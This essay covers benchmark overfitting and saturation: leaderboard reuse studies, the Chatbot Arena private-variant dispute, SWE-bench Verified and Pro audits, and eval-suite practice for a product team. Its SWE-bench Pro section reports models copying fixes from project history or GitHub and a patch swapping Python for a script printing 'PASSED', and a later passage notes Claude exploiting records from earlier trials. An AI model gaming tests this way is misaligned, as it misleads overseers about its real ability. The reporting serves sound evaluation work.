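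The Ladder guarantees only that the best score so far is about right. It gives no estimate for a version that falls short, so the team can't use it to tell whether a cheaper model is nearly as good. The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, up to a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about eight times as many tasks instead of the usual four. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data needed to maintain this protection grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Ten engineers who each have their own Ladder and share what they learn would pose a similar problem.

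When Blum and Hardt reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the original one. Little overfitting had occurred in the original contest. They suggest this is because anyone who uses a held-out set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best is in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

### What happened on ImageNet and Kaggle

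The best evidence that reuse does limited harm comes from two studies published in 2019. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned against for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions, collecting 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They then ran models from across that period on both the old and the new tests.

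Every model did worse on the new tests, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Ten years of optimising against the old tests doesn't seem to explain the drop. The order of the models barely changed, and the newest models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests, lost the least. Each extra point on the original ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. If the later gains had come from fitting the old images, they should have shrunk on new ones.

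Recht and colleagues divide the drop into an adaptivity gap caused by tuning to the test, a distribution gap caused by differences between the old and new images, and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, because 10,000 images give a margin of about one point. They attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images, and could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest candidate images. The design can't rule out some overfitting that affected all the models equally, but the results are strong evidence against the idea that years of progress weren't real.

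Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison because it randomly splits each test set in two. Entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and scores on the private part decide the winner. The two parts should be equally hard, so a large gap between an entrant's public and private scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

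They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. Public and private scores matched closely in all but one, which had an uneven split between the two parts. Among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, two more competitions stood out. One had a public test of only 90 examples, and the other drew its 4,000 or so examples from just seven people. Elsewhere, there was probably some overfitting, since gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would predict in many competitions, especially among the top submissions. But it typically lowered accuracy by less than one point, which is too little to matter much.

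The exceptions may be more relevant to a product team than the rule. The smallest public test among the four most popular accuracy contests had 3,171 examples, which gives a standard error below one percentage point. A suite of fifty tasks is closer in size to the contest with 90 examples. The shop could also repeat the problem of having 4,000 examples from only seven people, by writing 200 test conversations that cover only seven kinds of complaint.

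### Do these findings carry over to language models?

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing training settings, such as the learning rate, by test score. The experiment covered two image benchmarks and three tasks from GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark. For each of eight model designs per benchmark, they tried 30 random combinations of settings and compared the one that did best on the test set with the one that did best on separate validation data. They repeated this 30 times.

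Choosing settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy in every case. On the language tasks, the average inflation ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, usually less than the ordinary variation between runs. The same model came first on all five benchmarks whichever way the settings were chosen. Only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, and both pairs were practically tied.

Rankings stayed stable because every model had the same advantage of being tuned to the test. When Fregonara and colleagues gave that advantage to one model at a time and left its rivals with their validation-tuned scores, 18 of the 40 models overtook a competitor. A leaderboard is therefore much less reliable when only some developers tune to the test than when all of them do. In more conventional machine learning, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also finds that the problem is real but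 far from universal, with no overtuning in about 60% of searches.

The 2026 experiment used random search and small language models, with at most 142 million parameters. Fregonara and colleagues caution that methods which learn from earlier results could overfit more. Hill-climbing is such a method. An engineer who reads the failed tasks, rewrites the prompt to address them and reruns the suite gets far more information from each round than a random search does, and nobody has shown that the inflation stays small in that case.

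Stable rankings are also less reassuring when the leading models' scores are very close. The models that Recht and colleagues tested scored between 21% and 83% on the original ImageNet test, and they mostly kept their order on the new images because most of the gaps were large. But the leading model, at 82.9%, fell to third place, while the fourth, at 82.5%, rose to first. The gaps between the top models on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 questions, are about as small, so the ImageNet result gives no reason to trust their order.

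Another difference is that language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which can contain the test questions. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) attributes saturation both to more capable models and to the likely presence of test data in training. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies tested for harm from repeated scoring, so their reassuring results provide little evidence about leaked questions.

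### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each language model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers had tested many private versions there and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Many of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

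*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, in the months before Meta released Llama 4. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models brings Meta's total to 43. The paper's conference abstract says that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests many variants and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 rating points from 10 variants in a summary, but the main text is inconsistent with this, giving about 50 points from 20 variants. They also ran a small live test, in which two identical copies of one Cohere model got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

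LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, lets any developer test as many variants as capacity allows. It also objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. In its own simulation, based on real Arena data, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain from luck of about 11 points. A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation mixes up choosing a lucky variant with choosing a better one, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

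The operators are right about the simulation, and the live test with identical copies fits their account. The copies' ratings each had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so two equally good models would differ by around 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. That gap still moved one copy past four competitors, which shows how much a developer can gain from luck when a leaderboard is crowded.

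Arena can correct for that luck because new votes keep arriving. In May 2025, LMArena began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The label remained until the released model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. As of April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applies a similar label to any model that its developer tested anonymously before release. Developers may still test multiple variants. A fixed suite has no equivalent of fresh votes, so a lucky score remains uncorrected until someone writes new tasks.

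Fresh votes don't correct for a developer tuning a model to please Arena's voters. The two different versions of Cohere's larger model scored 38 points apart, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors that is hard to attribute to luck, although Cohere had rated both as strong candidates in internal tests. Choosing the higher-rated version makes sense only if Arena's voters want what the model's eventual users want.

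Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena's data by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of examples and raising the share from Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that the model would do better with human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena ratings, but a correlation across ordinary models need not hold for one trained on Arena-style data, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The experiment is good evidence that training on similar tasks can double a benchmark score, but weaker evidence that it would raise a model's Arena rating.

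Meta's Llama 4 is an example of the problem outside an experiment. In April 2025, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Arena entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version to rate it separately. More votes on the customised model would only have measured its appeal to Arena's voters more precisely.

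## When scores stop rising, is the limit in the model or in the test?

A score can stop rising because the remaining tasks are too hard for current models, or because the tests reject correct answers. Both happened on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. By early 2026, its best score was within about three points of a rough estimate of its noise ceiling. OpenAI switched to a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but stopped supporting Pro five months later after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Models had still reached 80% on Pro, partly because some had copied the answers.

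### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Someone reports a fault in a project by filing an issue, and a programmer submits a fix along with tests that check it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how SWE-bench turns these records into tasks.

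The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the original fix or the tests. The patch then has to pass two groups of tests. The first group failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks that the fault is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so it checks that nothing else has broken.

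In this design, the original programmer wrote the tests to check one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the model never sees, so a different fix that also repairs the fault can fail them.

In August 2024 the best systems solved 20% of SWE-bench. OpenAI suspected that many tasks were unfair and worked with 93 software developers to check a random sample of 1,699. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them removed it. They objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to vague issue descriptions in 38.3%, and the review removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

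GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, with no change to the model. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from removing hard tasks. Much of the model's apparent limit came from the original test.

### Narrow tests and wide tests

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, up only six points in six months. OpenAI then audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

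In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one issue is a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. A working solution that uses any other name for the function fails immediately.

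In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the task didn't ask for. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault, a missing solution to a certain kind of equation. The original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the one described and failed because of the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

Narrow and wide tests both reject correct work. These faults remained even though three developers had reviewed each task. One reason may be that some are hard to see until a capable model writes a sensible solution and the tests reject it.

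### Working out the ceiling

If 82 of the 500 tasks are unfair, a system that solves every fair task and no unfair ones would score 83.6% (418 tasks). The best score was 80.9%, which seems to leave less than three points to gain.

This estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of them may have unfair tests that o3 passed because it happened to make the same choices as the original programmer. An equally good system might choose differently and fail, so the ceiling could be lower. But a model can also pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the hidden requirement, so the ceiling could also be higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

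Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, made a separate estimate covering all 500 tasks. They gave two language models each task's issue and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict only if both models answered no. To check the method, they ran it on 67 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had unanimously found to reject valid solutions, and it flagged 65. It also flagged four of 94 tasks that reviewers and leading systems had found to be fine.

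On Verified, the method flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One of them is to stop a date selector from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. The top 30 systems on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

If b is the share of unfair tasks and g is the share of those that a sound system passes anyway, the highest score it can expect is

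ceiling = 1 − b(1 − g)

The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

| Unfair tasks out of 500 | Ceiling if it passes none of them | Ceiling if it passes 31% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 83.6% | 88.7% |
| 117 | 76.6% | 83.9% |

The lowest figure can't be a strict limit, because the best system had already scored 80.9%.

A score close to the ceiling also doesn't mean that a model has solved nearly all the fair tasks. Suppose the system that scored 80.9% had passed 31 of the 82 unfair tasks. It would then have solved about 374 of the 418 fair ones and failed about 44. The models still had weaknesses, but a developer whose model gained another three points could not tell whether it had improved at programming or at guessing.

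Aggarwal and Hu also tested how many rejected patches might be correct. They had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 systems, and 61% passed. Some of those patches were probably wrong, since looser tests accept more incorrect patches. When they forced the same model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Counting all the newly passing patches would raise the top systems' scores by up to 12 points, which is best read as an upper limit on how much the strict tests had lowered those scores.

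Wrong answer keys have a similar effect outside coding. They take marks from models that answer correctly and give them to models that repeat the examiner's mistake. Most of the benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' study had documented faults. Aggarwal and Hu also describe an automated tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, that has checked 168 benchmarks for faults in their instructions, test environments and grading. Such tools can flag a faulty task but misidentify the fault. A study that compared their reports with faults that maintainers had acknowledged found that counting every flagged task as a success overstated the detection rate by up to 54 percentage points.

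### Has the model seen the answers?

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning Verified was contamination. The projects behind the benchmark are public and popular, so their code, fixes and release notes are likely to be in the training data. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task includes a note that this parameter may have been added around Django 4.1.

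OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by using GPT-5 to question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the original fix and 15 turns per task to draw out details, and it changed its approach as it went. Another model judged how much each reply revealed beyond what was in the question, and a further check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the fix away. Staff then reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

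All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini produced a fix with the correct line numbers from little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not say how many tasks were affected.

Such exact recall is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model used its memory to solve the task, or that it would have failed without it. A good programmer who has read a fix may still be able to write one unaided. The absence of recall is also only weak evidence that the model didn't benefit from training on a fix, because that training can help it choose the right approach even if it can't recite the code.

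Less exact recall is harder to interpret. *Cross-Context Verification*, a 2026 paper on detecting contamination, cites a study in which models named the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% for files outside it. The 53% figure suggests a model can often get a path right without having seen the benchmark task, so only the difference between the two figures points to contamination.

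*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recall by having human experts reveal each issue piece by piece, from general to specific, to models that had no access to the code. Every model showed signs of having seen more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

They then tested whether familiarity affected scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, and reordered and partly rewrote the code without changing its behaviour. Scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Scores on newer tasks, written after the models' release, stayed about the same under the same disguises, so it is unlikely that the disguises had simply made the tasks harder.

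The experiment is better evidence than recall because it measures a change in performance. But it can't separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with the project. A model that has learned Django's code well will navigate the original code faster, which is useful to people who work with Django. We therefore can't attribute the whole drop in score to leaked answers.

A simpler check compares a model's successful solutions with the original fixes. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for its own coding tasks and found far less overlap than word-for-word copying would produce. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a fix and implement it with different code.

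### The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests were available. The data company Scale AI had built Pro to be harder, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Each task also lists requirements that the fix must meet, so models should have less to guess. OpenAI's probes found some contamination in Pro, but less often than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

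In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to the code then examined them and could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so some of those may also be broken.

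Some tests were too strict and some instructions left out requirements, as on Verified. Other instructions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space while the hidden test requires two. Other tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass.

### How could models score 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken?

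The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, the highest possible score would have been about 73% by the agents' count of broken tasks, or 66% by the engineers'.

Part of the explanation is that a broken test can be too easy. The agents labeled 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks this way, and the engineers labeled 9.4%. These tasks don't lower the ceiling, but leaving them out of the count of broken tasks raises it only to between 75% and 77%. To reach 80.3%, a system that solved every task except the unfair ones would still have to pass about 26 of those by the agents' labels, or 36 by the engineers'.

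Even when a test could reject a reasonable fix, a system could sometimes pass by making an ordinary choice that happened to match the test. Four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu used to check their method had tests like this, yet nearly all of the leading systems passed them, usually by choosing the same ordering or error message as the original programmer.

Models may also have memorised parts of the test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI noted evidence of memorisation on Pro when it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and that Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 said its checks had also flagged some problems on Pro.

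Some models could also look up the answer during the test. Pro's test environments included the full history of changes to each project's code, which contained the correct fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, had found Claude reading the answers in that history. A model with internet access could also find the fix on GitHub.

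Copying could raise scores substantially. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of the benchmark by Scale AI and Reflection AI, reports that one leading model copied the original fix word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 would lower a score of 80% to about 65%, although some may have failed because of ordinary variation between runs.

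CAIS, a non-profit that studies AI safety, ran several models with the project history hidden and GitHub blocked. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, three points below OpenAI's figure. Copying can't explain much of those two scores, so evaluators have to measure its effect for each model and test environment.

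Finally, weak tests accept wrong solutions. In one Pro task about a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse, the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never saved or found anything would pass. *What's in a Benchmark?*, a 2026 study of SWE-bench, cites two earlier estimates of how often wrong solutions pass. In a manual review of 251 patches from one system on the original benchmark, 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. Among patches from three systems that passed the tests on Verified, an average of 7.8% were wrong. The manual review also found that the issue text contained the complete solution in about a third of cases.

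A model could also interfere with the grading. The original version of Pro ran the tests in the environment where the model had been working. Dan and colleagues showed that a program could leave the project's code untouched, replace the Python software with a script that printed "PASSED", and receive full marks. In their runs, some models faked software packages that they couldn't download. Those solutions passed in the original environment but failed in a clean one.

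The published data don't show how much each of these routes contributed to the 80.3%. Two systems with the same score could have very different abilities if one solved the tasks and the other copied the fixes.

### Did OpenAI drop Pro because a rival had taken the lead?

OpenAI's retraction came a day after xAI released Grok 4.5. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) dates the retraction to 9 July and reports that commentators on X accused OpenAI of rejecting the benchmark because Grok had overtaken GPT-5.5 on it. TMTPost's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了* dates the Grok 4.5 release to 8 July.

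The audit must have started before that release, because five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews. It therefore can't have been a response to the release, but OpenAI could still have chosen when to publish the result.

OpenAI also had a longer-standing reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro, because rivals had been ahead on it for some time. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, about 20 points above OpenAI's reported score for GPT-5.4, according to backlist, a weak source that collected the scores from social media. The Decoder reported that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced its Pro tasks with Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's coding index and passed Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tool.

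But Artificial Analysis made that change in June, before Grok 4.5 came out, because models had been copying fixes from the project histories. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* confirms the date. (The index has since moved on again, to a benchmark called FrontierCode.)

Later audits also support OpenAI's finding. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University flagged 35% of Pro's tasks as too strict, though they could not measure their method's false-alarm rate on Pro. Another team rejected 270 of Pro's 731 tasks (37%) while building a benchmark for writing software tests, but its quality check also covered faults such as weak tests (*SWEPatchTest*, 2026).

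Scale AI had the most to lose from criticism of Pro, yet its researchers and their colleagues at Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. That figure overstates how many tasks were unfair, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control grading, for instance to run fewer unrelated tests. Excluding those repairs leaves 257 tasks, or 35% of the benchmark.

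So many of these estimates come out near a third partly by coincidence, since the audits counted different faults. The audits may also have flagged different tasks, but nobody can check this against OpenAI's audit because, as Ganhotra notes, OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks. Still, the main finding is well supported whatever OpenAI's motives were. OpenAI's decision to recommend Pro in February, five months before it published an audit of the tasks, is harder to defend.

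### What the repaired benchmark showed

For the repaired version, released in October 2026, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking problems that AI agents had flagged. If an instruction left out something the tests required, they added it. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or fix, then checked the revised instruction by solving the task from the new text alone. If the fault was in the tests, the engineers usually removed the task. The graders also blocked internet access except to the model itself, removed the fixes from the project history, and tested every patch in a clean environment.

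Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.3%, because the models were newer and some of the instructions were more helpful. The individual repairs are better evidence that the limit was in the test. One task asked for a list of the applications on a Mac, and the tests accepted only "Sample" where a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". No system had passed this task before, but all five systems tested passed once the instructions mentioned the difference. In 44 other runs by two models, the old grading software had failed because the model had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. No runs failed that way after the repair.

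Dan and colleagues caution that the models may still have memorised some of these public fixes. But for the leading models, many of the last failures on Pro clearly came from faults in the test. Weaker models had room to improve, with scores on 51 especially hard tasks ranging from 52.9% to 98.0%. The top four systems were too close to separate even on these tasks, and the researchers say ranking them would take harder tasks than Pro's public set contains.

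## What should a product team do as its own suite fills up?

A team whose product passes nearly every task in its suite should keep most of those tasks as a regression suite and write harder ones from recent failures. In the meantime, it can learn more from the old tasks by running each one many times, or by measuring cost and partial success. It also has to keep checking its graders, because people change their minds about what a good answer is as they read more answers, and a model-based grader can change without notice.

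### From the first tasks to two suites

The shop's team can take its first tasks from the checks staff already make by hand before a release, then from the bug tracker and support queue. Anthropic advises starting with the failures that matter most to users. A task is ready when two people who know the refund policy would independently reach the same verdict and the team has a reference solution that passes every grader.

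As the suite grows, it needs cases where each rule applies and cases where it doesn't. If every test customer deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds everyone gets full marks. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude. It wrote some questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and others that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

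Teams can start building evaluations early or late. Descript, whose agent edits videos, tests whether the agent avoids breaking things, does what the user asked, and does it well. Staff graded the results by hand at first. Language models now grade them using the product team's criteria, and people check the grading periodically. Descript now runs separate suites for measuring quality and catching regressions. Bolt already had a widely used agent when it started on evaluations, and built its system in three months. The system analyses the agent's code, sends browser agents to try out the apps, and uses language models to grade qualities such as following instructions. Anthropic gives no before-and-after results for either company, so these cases don't show how much the suites helped.

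*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes how a suite grew for Lucy, Rechat's assistant for estate agents. Lucy had stopped improving because each fix caused new failures elsewhere. The team wrote hundreds of small code checks and kept updating them as users found new ways to make Lucy fail. One check has Lucy create a contact and then look it up, and it passes only if the database returns exactly one match.

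Hill-climbing gradually turns failed tasks into passed ones, which can then move to the regression suite. The team should run a task more than a few times before moving it. If the assistant succeeds in 70% of trials, it has a 34% chance of passing three in a row but only a 3% chance of passing ten. If the regression suite has fifty tasks that each pass 99% of the time, about 40% of runs will include at least one failure even if the product hasn't changed. An engineer should therefore rerun a failed task several times before looking for a bug.

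A course page from Anthropic shows with an example why old tasks are worth keeping. An insurer's coding agent has an instruction never to log the full response to a customer's query. An engineer deletes that line to shorten the instructions, since another check already keeps tagged personal data out of the logs. The agent then logs an untagged free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. A task based on an earlier code change catches the problem before the edit goes live. The page recommends turning every incident in the live product into a permanent test.

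Sometimes a team also has to change the kind of task it uses, as the code review company Qodo did when it moved from one-attempt coding problems to agent tasks. Harder one-attempt problems might still have missed the new model's gains. The shop's suite could miss gains in the same way if all its tasks end after one reply.

### When 97% and 93% are a tie

Suppose the shop's suite now has 100 tasks. The old version of the assistant passes 93 and the new one passes 97. Both versions pass 90 of the tasks. The new version passes seven that the old one fails, and the old version passes three that the new one fails.

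A sign test ignores the 90 ties and asks how often two equally good versions would split the other ten at least this unevenly. If each of those tasks is a coin toss, the probability is

p = 2 × (1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 2¹⁰ = 0.34

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways one version can win none, one, two or three of the ten tasks, and multiplying by 2 includes the same outcomes for the other version. Equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. For pass-or-fail results, this calculation is the exact McNemar test, which *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) uses to compare two set-ups of a coding agent.

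If two versions disagree on ten tasks, the new one would need to win at least nine of them to get below the usual 5% significance threshold. With only five such tasks, even winning all of them gives p = 0.06. Once a suite is so full that two versions disagree on five tasks or fewer, no result can show a significant difference between them.

More tasks would help, but the team would need a lot of them. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number required:

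N = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

Here δ is the gap between the versions, σ is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, and 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% threshold. For the shop, δ = 0.04 and σ = 0.31, so it would need about 480 tasks of the same kind.

Better-chosen tasks are far more efficient. If the team replaced 30 of the 90 ties with tasks that split in the same 7 to 3 ratio, the new version would win 28 to 12, and p would fall to 0.017. Until then, the team can reasonably ship the new version if it costs no more than the old one, but paying double for it would be unwise, because 7 to 3 is only weak evidence in its favour.

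### Finding the tasks that still separate versions

A task that every version passes, or every version fails, can't help rank them, so the team needs a record of which past versions passed each task. In *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks, all 13 models passed 19 of the 105 tasks and all 13 failed another 27, so the ranking by pass rate depended on the remaining 59.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts passed. The information a task gives about ability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its pass rate. This value is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.02 at 98%. On seven agent benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and kept the ranking of agents largely intact. The average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for randomly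 chosen tasks and 0.64 for the hardest ones. A team that keeps only the hardest tasks when its suite fills up may therefore make its rankings worse.

The rule needs results from at least five to ten earlier versions, and a large jump in capability can make the selected tasks obsolete. Two versions of one product are likely to be more alike than the agents Ndzomga compared, so fewer tasks may separate them. A product team should select tasks using results from older versions, excluding the two it is about to compare. Otherwise it would favor tasks on which those two did well or badly by chance.

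A middling pass rate also doesn't prove that a task is sound. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks rejected from a benchmark of command-line work. Ambiguous tasks had an average pass rate of 17% and broken ones 18%, so a filter that keeps tasks in Ndzomga's range would tend to drop them. But tasks whose graders a model could cheat averaged 41%, well inside that range, so the filter would tend to keep them.

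The only reliable check is to read the transcripts. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in all 100 trials, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because a grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. After a researcher fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

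### Getting more range from the same tasks

The team can make every task stricter by requiring the assistant to succeed in all of k trials. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced this measure as pass^k. An assistant that succeeds in 98% of trials on every task has an 82% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.98¹⁰). At 99% per trial, the chance is 90%, so a gap of one percentage point grows to nearly nine.

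The larger gap in the strict score is not stronger evidence, because the noise grows as well. With 100 tasks and ten trials of each, the one-point gap in the average pass rate and the nine-point gap in the strict score are both about 1.8 standard errors. With a single trial of each task, the one-point gap would be only 0.6 standard errors. Precision improves because the team runs 1,000 trials instead of 100, whichever score it reports.

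The strict score does add information about how failures are spread across tasks. An assistant that always passes 98 of 100 tasks and always fails the other two has an average and a strict score of 98%. An assistant that fails every task one time in fifty has the same average but a strict score of 82%. The first assistant needs only two specific repairs to reach 100%, while the second needs to become more consistent on every task.

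In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of trials but passed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. A team that compared only their average success rates would badly underestimate the difference in reliability. If Claude's pass rate had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times, so its failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

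*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that raising the single-trial rate to the power k is valid only if the trials are independent. Each trial therefore needs a fresh copy of the shop's database. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking at records left by earlier trials. Repeated trials can also reveal partial progress. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a paired test that detects when a task improves from one success in three trials to two, which a strict count would miss.

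Speed and cost can keep improving after the pass rate has reached its ceiling. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the cost of a success has to include failed attempts, recovery and review. Suppose one version passes 97 of 100 tasks at 10 cents per conversation, and another passes 93 at 4 cents. Counting only the model's charges, each success costs about 10 cents with the first version and 4 cents with the second. If staff also spend $8 fixing each failure, those figures rise to about 35 cents and 65 cents, so the first version is less expensive overall, provided the four-point gap is real.

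Partial credit can show progress on tasks that the assistant still fails. Anthropic recommends it because an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but can't complete the refund, is better than one that fails immediately. *AI Evals* warns against scoring answers from 1 to 5, since people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and tend to choose the middle scores. It recommends several pass-or-fail checks instead, such as whether the answer includes each of five expected facts. The shop can follow both by tracking each check separately and counting a task as passed only if every check passes, because a customer may still have no refund after the assistant gets three steps out of four right.

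### Error analysis
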